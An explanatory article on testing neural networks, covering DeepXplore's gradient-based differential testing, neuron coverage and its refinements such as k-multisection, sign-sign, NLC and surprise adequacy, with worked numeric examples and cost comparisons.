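# Coverage-guided fuzzing and gradient-based differential testing of neural networks

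## What problem were these testing tools built to solve?

Coverage-guided fuzzing and gradient-based differential testing are two automatic ways of searching for inputs on which a neural network fails. Both come from ordinary software engineering, where programmers have long used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of machine-made inputs, and differential testing, which runs several programs that do the same job and looks for places where they disagree. From 2017 on, researchers adapted these ideas to neural networks, programs that learn a task such as reading handwritten digits or steering a car from examples. The resulting tools don't need anyone to write down the right answer for each test, and many guide the search by tracking how much of the network's internals the tests have exercised.

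Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, presented what they believed to be the first efficient tool for testing large networks using information about their internal workings. Their leading example is a network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which takes a frame from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs a steering angle. Given one road photograph, the network correctly steers left. Given a slightly darker version of the same photograph, it steers right, at an angle that would have sent a car into the guard rail. The networks were run on recorded frames, so no car crashed.

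The usual way of testing a network would probably not have found this. Developers collect examples, have people label each one with the right answer, keep some of the labelled examples out of training, and count how often the network gets those right. The driving networks did very well on this kind of test. Pei and colleagues trained three variants of the design on 101,396 frames from a public dataset, tested them on 5,614 others, and reported accuracies between 99.91% and 99.96%. These figures are one minus the average squared error in the steering angle, not the share of frames on which the car would have stayed on the road, and a few large errors barely change an average over thousands of frames.

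Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so inputs that are rare in training are also rare in testing. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. Suppose it wrongly answers "car" whenever it detects both a nose and a lot of red. Only something like a photograph of a clown would expose the fault, and a random test set is unlikely to include one. They also point to two real accidents, in which a Google car hit a bus and a Tesla drove into a white trailer against a bright sky. They cite press reports for the accidents but give no source for their claim that neither company's test set included the situation.

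Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes manual labelling as expensive, time-consuming and error-prone. Even experts struggle with some tasks. A security professional, for example, often can't tell whether a file is malicious without running it in isolation, which takes time. Testers also can't check a network against a specification, as they could with an ordinary program. The network learns its rules from training data instead of having programmers write them, so no document states what a driving network should do on a dim left-hand bend.

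### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel. The calculation runs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight specific to that connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. One of the most popular such functions, ReLU, leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is called the neuron's activation, and it feeds into the next layer.

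Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two input numbers, two layers of three neurons each, and an output, and all biases are zero. The first neuron has weights 4 and 1, so for the input (0, 1) its sum is 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The second has weights 0 and −2, which gives −2, and ReLU turns that into 0. The third has weights −1 and 1 and gives 1. The next layer turns the activations (1, 0, 1) into (3, 0, 8). On this input, four of the six neurons are active and two are inactive. Real networks do the same on a larger scale. The fifteen that Pei and colleagues tested ranged from 52 neurons to 94,059.

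The output layer of a network that sorts inputs into classes has one number per class. A last step usually rescales these numbers into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Despite its name, a class probability is only a score that the network computes, and the network can give "car" a score of 0.99 when that answer is wrong. The steering networks output an angle instead of class probabilities.

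Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training adjusts them bit by bit so that the outputs on labelled examples come closer to the labels, and it finds the direction of each adjustment from a gradient. A gradient is a list of slopes: for each number that one could change, it gives how fast some chosen quantity rises or falls as that number changes. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed. The testing tools turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input:

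$$G = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the activation of any neuron, in the output layer or before it. In the toy network, if $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs, the first neuron of the second layer works out to $7a + 3b$ for inputs near (0, 1). Its gradient there is (7, 3). Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.01 therefore raises the activation from 3 to 3.07, and a tester who wants that neuron to fire harder knows to push $a$ first. For a photograph the gradient has one entry per pixel, and it shows which pixels to brighten or darken so that, say, the score for "car" falls. Repeating the step many times is gradient ascent on the input. It requires access to the weights, and it works because a network is a smooth enough function to have slopes nearly everywhere. A conventional program full of if-statements generally offers no such slope to follow.

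### Recognising a wrong answer without a label

A tester can use gradients to move an input in a chosen direction, but still needs a way to judge whether the resulting output is wrong. Software engineers call this a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and note that without an automatic oracle a human has to decide. For a neural network, the usual oracle is a label that a human assigned in advance, but a tool that generates thousands of new inputs has no labels for them.

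Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same input to several systems that should agree and treating a disagreement as a sign of error. Engineers have used it on C compilers, Java virtual machines, PDF viewers and the code that checks websites' security certificates. It is fairly easy to apply to neural networks because developers often train several for the same task. If one self-driving network steers left at a bend and two others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The disagreement doesn't reveal which, so when Pei and colleagues need an answer, they use the majority's, assuming that most of the networks are more likely to be right than one.

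Differential testing can't detect an error that all the networks share, because it produces no disagreement. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it minor in practice, reasoning that developers mostly build and train networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to share mistakes. The paper gives no count of shared mistakes, and the networks in its experiments are not good examples of independence. The three driving networks are variants of one design trained on the same frames, and the three digit readers belong to one family trained on the same 60,000 images. Networks trained on the same data can easily develop the same gaps, so the method presumably misses more errors than Pei and colleagues suggest.

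The other way around the problem needs only one model. It uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 to ten decimal places, but she knows that it equals the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. For a steering network, a plausible relation is that slightly darkening an image should not change the turn. The guard-rail pair violates this relation, which makes the example easy to grasp, although DeepXplore itself searches by comparing networks. Odena and Goodfellow recount in *TensorFuzz* (2018) that Tian and colleagues tested self-driving networks this way, by blurring and shearing road images and looking for changes in behaviour.

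A metamorphic relation is useful only if its rule holds for the altered input. A road photograph that is darkened too much no longer shows the road, and a handwritten 6 turned upside down should be read as a 9. The relation can also hold while the network is wrong, for instance if it steers into the guard rail on both pictures. The safest rule is the one behind adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice: if two images look identical, the answers should be identical. Pei and colleagues object that this rule limits a search to invisible changes, because a person must check that any larger change leaves the right answer the same. Comparing several networks lets a tool make visible changes, such as different lighting or dirt on the lens, without that check. The altered picture must still be a valid input, one for which a correct answer exists, or a disagreement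 between networks isn't evidence of an error.

### How fuzzers search ordinary software

Part of the oracle problem is easy for conventional programs, because a program that crashes or hangs is nearly always at fault, whatever it was supposed to compute. Fuzzers exploit this by running a program on many inputs and watching for failures of this kind. However, purely random inputs rarely get past a program's first checks. A program that expects an image file, for example, rejects random bytes at once, so the fuzzer doesn't reach bugs deeper in the code.

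Coverage-guided fuzzing deals with that by measuring how much of the code each input reaches. Two of the most popular tools are AFL and libFuzzer. AFL++, the successor to AFL, follows a simple loop described in its document *The afl-fuzz approach*. The tester supplies some starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer takes one from its queue, trims it, and produces many mutants by flipping bits, overwriting bytes or splicing in pieces of other files. It runs the program on each mutant while extra instructions inside the program record the path taken through the code. If a mutant triggers a step between parts of the code that no earlier input triggered, the fuzzer adds it to the queue, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and the loop starts again. The growing set of inputs is called the corpus.

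The documentation for LLVM's libFuzzer includes a small function that crashes if its input begins with "HI!", checking the three characters one after another. A random three-byte string has about one chance in 16.8 million of matching. Each correct character opens a new branch, and the fuzzer saves inputs that reach new code and builds on them. Starting with no seed inputs, it saves mutants at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 in the sample log. The log is abridged after run 1,832, and the crash appears after the gap.

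*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes a more striking case. AFL started with a text file containing only the word "hello" and tested a program that reads JPEG images. Within a millisecond or so, it found a first byte that sent the program down a slightly different path, and it kept that file. A change to the second byte then produced a valid file header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a complete image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall, without any knowledge of the JPEG format. The post also notes that if a program compares a whole password in a single step, a nearly correct guess runs the same code as any other wrong guess, so the fuzzer can't detect that it is close. Coverage therefore guides a search only when partial progress towards a bug produces new coverage.

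### Why code coverage fails on a network

New inputs to a neural network add almost no code coverage. A network's code consists mostly of matrix multiplications, each followed by the same simple function applied to every number. Odena and Goodfellow point out that the code may contain many branches, but that these mostly depend on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes. The network therefore runs much the same lines and branches for a photograph of a cat as for one of a lorry, but on different numbers.

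Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs through each of their fifteen networks, three per dataset. They measured the share of lines of Python code that ran and what they call neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one of the ten inputs drove above a threshold. For this test they set the threshold at 0.75, after rescaling activations to between 0 and 1 in layers whose outputs had a different range.

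| Dataset | Line coverage | Neuron coverage across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Road frames (Udacity) | 100% | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| PDF malware (Contagio/VirusTotal) | 100% | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Android malware (Drebin) | 100% | 10% to 28.6% |

A single input was already enough to run every line of code for most of the networks, so a fuzzer that keeps mutants only when they reach new lines would keep nothing after its first few runs. The measurement covers only the Python code, but Odena and Goodfellow's point about matrix sizes gives reason to expect little more from the compiled code beneath it.

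The neuron coverage column shows that neuron coverage can still increase when code coverage cannot, as a search signal must, but it doesn't show that inactive neurons hide mistakes. How much it can increase also depends on the activation threshold. On MNIST, Pei and colleagues' complete test set of 10,000 images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Odena and Goodfellow, who describe the measure as counting any activation above zero, cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 randomly chosen MNIST images brought a digit classifier close to 100% coverage.

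## What does it mean to cover a neural network?

Almost any input runs all of a network's code, so a useful coverage measure has to look at the numbers flowing through the network instead. The simplest such measure is the neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues, the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold:

$$NC(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ out(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

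Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests, $out(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$, and $t$ the threshold. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper mistakenly has ∀, "for all", in its place, which would count a neuron as covered only if every test activates it. The paper's own text counts a neuron as covered when its output passes the threshold for at least one input, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) restates the measure with ∃. To guide a search, coverage must also be able to rise as tests accumulate, and under "for all" an extra test could never raise it.

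Suppose a layer has three neurons whose outputs on the training data ranged from 0 to 1. Two tests produce the outputs (0.9, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.7). At a threshold of 0, the tests cover the first and third neurons, so neuron coverage is 2/3. At a threshold of 0.75, they cover only the first, and coverage falls to 1/3.

Pei and colleagues argue for the measure on the grounds that different neurons tend to detect different features, so activating more neurons uses more of the network's learned rules. As a check, they ran a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons on pairs of images. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and images of two different digits shared 45.9. The set of active neurons therefore depends on what the image shows. But by this logic, a test set with a few ordinary examples of each digit would score well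 even if it contained no unusual digits.

### Thresholds, scaling and what counts as a neuron

Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, because a neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on to the next layer. Any higher value is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard test sets of 10,000 images through several image classifiers and measured neuron coverage at four thresholds:

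| Network | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 96.1% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet20 (small colour photographs) | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |

ResNet20 looks almost fully tested at 0.5 and barely tested at 0.75, on the same images.

A single threshold also makes little sense if one layer's outputs run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50. In such cases, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest. In the three-neuron example, this turns (0.9, 0, 0.2) into (1, 0, 0.22) and (0, 0, 0.7) into (0, 0, 1), so coverage at 0.75 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Rescaling measures a neuron's activity relative to the rest of its layer, so the most active neuron always ends up at 1, however small its output. A test that produced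 (0.009, 0, 0.002) would score the same as the first one.

Coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the picture and record a result at each position. The grid of results from one set of weights is called a channel. A tester can count each channel as one neuron or each position in it as a separate neuron. Pei and colleagues appear to count channels. They list 14,888 neurons for VGG-16, a well-known photograph classifier, but its first layer alone would have 3.2 million if each position counted (64 channels of 224 × 224 positions). Their total exactly matches a count of one neuron for each channel in the convolutional layers and in the pooling layers, which shrink the grids, plus one for each unit in the ordinary layers at the end.

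A tool that counts each channel as one neuron has to reduce the channel's thousands of values to one. If a channel outputs 0.9 at one position out of a hundred and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 0.9 and its average is 0.009, so a small object in the corner of a picture might or might not activate the neuron, depending on the tool. The total number of neurons also varies between papers. Usman and colleagues' percentages for LeNet-1 are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 neurons, while Pei and colleagues count 52. The gap is also ten for the two larger digit-recognition networks. That matches the ten output classes, so presumably one team counted the output layer both before and after its conversion into probabilities. Such differences make coverage figures from different papers hard to compare.

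### Why plain neuron coverage fills up so quickly

Sun and colleagues found that 25 random digit images nearly saturate neuron coverage, which the overlap experiment makes less surprising. Two images of different digits activate an average of 83.6 neurons each and share 45.9, so together they cover about 121 of the 268 neurons, or 45%. A few dozen more images reach most of the rest. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a handful of training inputs can bring neuron coverage to 100%, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes the measure as a coarse and insufficient criterion.

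Once coverage is full, a suite of 25 images scores the same as one of 10,000, and a coverage-guided fuzzer stops keeping new mutants. Usman and colleagues say this happens because, unlike in ordinary programs, nearly every test of a network exercises nearly every neuron, and changes in the network's behaviour come from changes in the values the neurons output.

### Finer measurements of single neurons

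In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) therefore looked at which values each neuron takes. They ran the training data through the network and recorded every neuron's lowest and highest output, $low_n$ and $high_n$. They treated the range between these values as the neuron's main working region and everything outside it as corner cases. They measured coverage of both because mistakes can occur in either.

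For the main region they cut each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and counted how many of them the tests reach. This is k-multisection neuron coverage:

$$KMNC(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists x \in T,\ out(n, x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

where $S_i^n$ is the $i$-th section of neuron $n$'s range. With four sections in the three-neuron example, the first neuron's outputs of 0.9 and 0 fall into two sections, the second neuron's two zeros into one, and the third neuron's 0.2 and 0.7 into two. Coverage is 5/12.

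Neuron boundary coverage measures how many corner cases the tests reach. It adds the number of neurons that some test pushes above $high_n$ to the number that some test pushes below $low_n$, then divides by twice the number of neurons. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side, because unusually active neurons may carry informative patterns, and divides by the number of neurons. Both are zero in the example. A third test that drove the first neuron to 1.3 would raise boundary coverage to 1/6 and strong activation coverage to 1/3. A ReLU neuron can't output less than zero, so if its lowest training output was zero, no test can push it below $low_n$ and boundary coverage can't reach 1.

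Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test. It uses no training ranges or thresholds. With $k = 1$, coverage in the example is 2/3, because the first neuron is the most active on one test and the third on the other. Ma and colleagues also counted top-k patterns, which are distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all the layers.

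These measures do fill up more slowly. The 10,000 digit test images covered 70.4% of sections in LeNet-4 with 1,000 sections per neuron, and 39.7% with 10,000. This is partly because one test can reach at most one section of each neuron. Ma and colleagues tested their photograph classifiers on 5,000 images, so with 10,000 sections the score could not have passed 50%. It was 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50. The pattern count has the opposite problem to neuron coverage. Even with $k = 1$, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so at that scale the pattern count does little more than count the images.

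Boundary coverage can also vary widely between measurements. Ma and colleagues report 43.3% for LeNet-1 on the standard digit test set, while Usman and colleagues report 0.87% for the same design and images. The two teams used different trained copies of the network, which may explain some of the gap. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the tests are good, since a meaningless image can presumably push neurons out of their training range just as an unusual but valid one can.

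### Which neurons matter, and how they affect each other

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, objected that such criteria only count neurons that meet some condition, without considering what those neurons contribute to the decision. They instead distribute the network's output score for each training input backward, layer by layer, giving more of it to neurons with larger outputs and stronger connections. They select the neurons that receive the most in total, group each one's training outputs into a few clusters, and measure the share of cluster combinations that the tests produce. Ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049 combinations, so a tester can practically track only a few neurons.

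Sun and colleagues borrowed instead from aviation. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a NASA-developed criterion that avionics guidance applies to the most critical software. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
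|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, tests 3 and 4 only in b, and tests 1 and 4 only in c. In each pair, the two tests have different outcomes.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if ReLU passes its sum on unchanged and negative if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. A connected pair of neurons is covered if, between two of the tests, the earlier neuron changes sign, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron also changes sign. Sign-sign coverage is the share of connected pairs that are covered. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at threshold 0, because a neuron that changes sign must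 have been active on one of the two tests. Three related criteria replace one or both sign changes with a large enough change in value, and the tester has to define what counts as large enough.

Sun and colleagues illustrate a covered pair with the hand-worked network, which has two inputs and two layers of three neurons. On the input (0.1, 0), the first layer's sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1. On (0, −1), they are −1, 2 and −1. Only the first neuron changes sign, since a sum of zero counts as positive. The first neuron in the next layer also changes sign, from 0.8 to −14, so the pair formed by these two neurons counts as covered.

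But the earlier neuron did not cause that change. The later neuron multiplies the first layer's outputs by 2, −7 and 1, so the whole drop to −14 comes from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. If only the first neuron had switched off, the sum would have been 0, which still counts as positive. Holding the other signs fixed is a looser requirement than MC/DC's, because a neuron's output can change while its sign stays the same, whereas a true-or-false condition that keeps its value has not changed at all.

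Sign-sign coverage is harder to saturate than neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues applied it to whole channels to keep it manageable. On the standard digit test set, they measured 5.8% for LeNet-1 and 10.6% for LeNet-5, compared with 100% and 96.1% for neuron coverage at threshold 0. A search designed to increase sign-sign coverage does much better. On ten small digit classifiers, Sun and colleagues used a solver to look for a second input that would complete a pair with each given input, and they reached between 86.7% and 100%.

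### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how much the tests differ from the training data, rather than how much of the network they use. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) defines the surprise of an input as the difference between the network's behaviour on that input and on the training data. A good test should be surprising, but not excessively so. Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz also measures distances between activations, but it compares a new input with those already in the fuzzer's corpus.

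*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes the two versions of surprise. Both use an input's activations in one chosen layer. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the activations of training inputs from the predicted class cluster around those of the new input, and an input in a sparse region is surprising. The distance-based version finds the nearest training input of the same class, then that training input's nearest neighbour from another class. It compares the first distance with the second, so an input scores high if it lies far from its own class and close to the border with another.

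Testers measure coverage of surprise in the same way as coverage of a neuron's range. They set a lower and an upper bound, divide the interval between them into sections, and count the sections that the tests reach. The upper bound should exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple given to a network that reads traffic signs. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on choosing the bounds for a new network. On the advice of the measure's inventors, they used the smallest and largest values among their own test inputs, so the upper bound excluded none of those inputs.

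### Whole layers and causes

Yuan and colleagues tried to capture how neurons vary together in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). Their criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, treats a layer as one unit. For every pair of neurons in it, it takes the covariance, which is large and positive when the two outputs rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, or how widely its output spreads. The layer's score is the sum of the absolute values:

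$$NLC = \sum_i \sum_j |\sigma_{ij}|, \quad \sigma_{ij} = E[(n_i - E[n_i])(n_j - E[n_j])]$$

where $n_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $E$ the average over the tests. This needs no activation threshold or sections. It also registers combinations that single-neuron measures miss, such as two neurons that are each often active but never at the same time. In the three-neuron example, the first neuron has a variance of 0.2025, the third 0.0625, and their covariance is −0.1125, which counts twice. The score is 0.49. The score has no fixed maximum, so it can rank two test sets but can't tell a tester when to stop.

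Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion and found that only NLC met all of them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC breaks two other basic rules: coverage should never fall when a tester adds a test, and it shouldn't depend on the order of the tests. Both failures can happen in the example. If a tester adds a third test with outputs (0.45, 0, 0.45), the average of the other two, the spread shrinks and the score drops from 0.49 to 0.33.

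One variant avoids the drop by keeping a test only if it increases the overall size of the covariances. It would reject the third test and stay at 0.49. But if the average test comes first, the variant keeps all three and ends at 0.33, so the score depends on the order of the tests.

Causality-aware coverage, described alongside NLC in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with the problem in the sign-sign example. It treats the network as a graph in which neurons influence neurons in the next layer, and measures the share of those connections that a tester could rediscover from the test outputs alone. To check a connection from $x$ to $y$, it scales down the other neurons feeding $y$, with larger reductions for neurons that vary more with $x$, and recomputes $y$. If a statistical test still finds that $y$ depends on $x$, the connection counts as recovered.

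### How the cost grows

Ren and colleagues give formulas for the memory and computation each criterion needs, apart from running the network itself. The table shows the results for ten layers of 1,000 neurons, 60,000 training inputs and 1,000 tests, ignoring constant factors.

| Criterion | Values to store | Steps | If every layer doubles in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 10,000 | 10 million | × 2 |
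| Top-k neuron coverage | 10,000 | 100 million | slightly over × 2 |
| Boundary, strong activation | 30,000 | about 600 million | × 2 |
| k-multisection, 1,000 sections | 10 million | about 11 billion | × 2 |
| NLC | 10 million | 5 billion | × 4 |
| Causality-aware, three layers | 3 million | 1.5 billion, plus the statistical tests | × 4 |
| Sign-sign | 9 million | 100 trillion | × 4 |

Running the 1,000 tests through such a network takes about 9 billion multiplications if every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so measuring neuron coverage adds almost no computation. The figure for k-multisection coverage is high because Ren and colleagues count a check of every section. A program can find the right section with a single division, which removes most of that work. Finding the training ranges requires running the network over all the training data, which takes a lot of computation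 but happens only once.

NLC stores a value for every pair of neurons in a layer, so its memory use grows with the square of the layer's width. Sign-sign coverage also compares every test with every other, so doubling the number of tests quadruples the work. Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their main study for this reason. The memory and computation needed for surprise grow only in proportion to the width of the chosen layer, but also in proportion to the size of the training set. In this example, the distance-based version would have to store 60 million activations and, without shortcuts, compare each test with all 60,000 training inputs.

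Path-driven coverage is worse still, because it considers every route through several consecutive layers and every combination of active and inactive neurons along it. Even with routes of only three neurons, this network has 64 billion cases to cover. Ren and colleagues ruled out criteria of that kind for language models, along with sign-sign and top-k coverage. They kept neuron coverage, the range-based measures, NLC and causality-aware coverage.

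## How can gradients find inputs on which models disagree?

Coverage measures which parts of a network the tests have reached, but a search also needs a direction in which to change the input. DeepXplore gets that direction from gradients. It starts from an input on which several networks agree and changes it step by step, trying to make one network switch its answer and to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues combined these goals because high coverage alone may expose few errors, while a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same error in slightly different inputs.

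### One pass of DeepXplore

The tester supplies some unlabelled seeds, at least two networks trained for the same task, and a target for neuron coverage. DeepXplore then works through the seeds:

1. It takes a seed that every network puts in the same class, $c$.
2. It picks one of the networks at random.
3. It computes a score for the current input. The score rises when the other networks become more confident in $c$, when the picked network becomes less confident in $c$, and when a neuron that has so far been inactive outputs more.
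4. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input, edits the gradient so that the changed input stays realistic, and adds a multiple of it to the input.
5. It runs all the networks on the new input. If the picked network now disagrees with the others, DeepXplore saves the input, records which neurons it activated and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

The score is

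$$obj(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, $j$ is the picked network, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of an inactive neuron $n$, which DeepXplore draws afresh at each step. The tester sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more effort into changing the picked network's answer and less into keeping the other networks' answers where they are. A larger $\lambda_2$ puts more effort into coverage.

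The search cycles through the seeds until the saved inputs reach the coverage target. The printed algorithm sets no limit on the number of steps for one seed, so the search would get stuck on a seed that never leads to a disagreement. The formula also needs a class $c$, and the paper doesn't give an equivalent for the steering networks or say how far apart two steering angles must be to count as a disagreement.

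### A search small enough to do by hand

Suppose two networks each decide whether an input shows a car, and the input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first network's probability for "car" is $\sigma(x_1)$ and the second's is $\sigma(x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $z = 0$. Each network answers "car" when its probability is above 0.5.

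The seed is (2, 1), which both networks classify as a car. Suppose DeepXplore picks the second network, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and a step size of 2. The score is then $\sigma(x_1) - \sigma(x_2)$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, so the gradient at the seed is (0.105, −0.197). Adding twice the gradient to the seed gives (2.210, 0.607).

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First network, P(car) | Second network, P(car) |
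|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 2.210 | 0.607 | 0.901 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 2.388 | 0.150 | 0.916 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 2.542 | −0.347 | 0.927 | 0.414 |

After three steps the second network no longer answers "car", and DeepXplore saves the input.

The number of steps depends on which network DeepXplore randomly picks. If it had picked the first network, it would have needed seven steps, because that network starts out more confident and the logistic curve is flatter there. With $\lambda_1 = 2$ and the original pick, two steps would have been enough. A very confident network can stall the search. If $x_2$ started at 10, the slope would be about 0.00005 and the first step would move $x_2$ by less than 0.0001. A tester can avoid this by rescaling the gradient to a fixed size before each step.

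### What the search may change

Without restrictions, gradient ascent on a photograph usually produces noise that no camera would record. Pei and colleagues considered building realism into the optimisation, but found that most of the rules they needed didn't fit that approach. DeepXplore instead edits the gradient before each step. Because the seed is realistic, every later input also follows the rules if each step does.

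DeepXplore has three rules for changing images. The first imitates a change in lighting by adding the same amount to every pixel if the average of the gradient is positive, or subtracting it if the average is negative. The second imitates something blocking part of the lens by confining the changes to one small rectangle, which can be anywhere in the image. The third imitates dirt by choosing several tiny patches and only allowing them to get darker.

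The malware detectors take lists of features as input instead of pixels. The Android detectors use 545,333 yes-or-no features, and DeepXplore can change only those in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It can turn a feature on but not off, so the app keeps the permissions it needs. For PDF files, it keeps each feature within limits from earlier research and rounds changes to whole numbers.

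Apart from a figure of examples, all of the image experiments used only the lighting rule, which changes all the pixels together. The search can therefore vary only the overall brightness, and a gradient with thousands of entries is used only to decide whether to brighten or darken the image. A tester could explore nearly the same images without gradients by trying a few dozen brightness levels for each seed. Pei and colleagues compare DeepXplore with randomly chosen test images and adversarial examples, but not with a brightness sweep, so their image results give little idea of how much the gradients contributed.

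### Does an inactive neuron have a slope to follow?

In networks that use ReLU, the coverage term can fail to affect the gradient. Pei and colleagues set the activation threshold at 0 in their main search runs, so an inactive neuron is one that outputs exactly zero. If its weighted sum is well below zero, a small change to the input leaves the output at zero. The neuron's gradient is then zero, and adding its output to the score does not change the score's gradient.

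In the hand-worked network, the neuron with weights 0 and −2 is in this state on the input (0, 1), so the gradient of its output is (0, 0). The sum before ReLU has the gradient (0, −2), which correctly points towards a smaller second number. Following this gradient for six steps with a step size of 0.1 lowers the second number from 1 to −0.2, and the neuron fires.

Pei and colleagues define $f_n$ as the neuron's output, so the coverage term can only push neurons that are already firing. The term still has some use because DeepXplore updates its list of covered neurons only when it saves an input. A neuron on the uncovered list may therefore be active on the current input, and pushing it further helps keep it active until the search saves something. A threshold above zero also helps a little, since a neuron that outputs 0.1 counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.25 but still has a nonzero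 gradient. Drawing a new neuron at every step presumably weakens the term further, because pushes towards different neurons don't accumulate. These weaknesses may partly explain why the term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point in Pei and colleagues' comparison of searches with and without it.

Later work avoided the zero slope. In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) increase the neuron's sum before ReLU instead of its output. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that doesn't use slopes. It requires the chosen neuron to switch on while every neuron in earlier layers stays on or off as before. With those states fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, so a standard solver for linear problems can search for an input that meets these conditions.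 If the two inputs in the hand-worked example were pixel brightnesses, which can't be negative, the neuron could never fire. The solver would then find no solution, while a gradient search would keep running.

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) introduces L0-TRE, a tool that looks for the input closest to the existing tests that activates a given neuron. L0-TRE reached much higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore in each of DeepXplore's three image modes, although the comparison comes from L0-TRE's own developers.

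### How much DeepXplore found, and how fast

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, which by their count have 132,057 neurons in total. Most of those neurons are in ResNet50, a photograph classifier. For each run, they drew 2,000 seeds at random from the test set.

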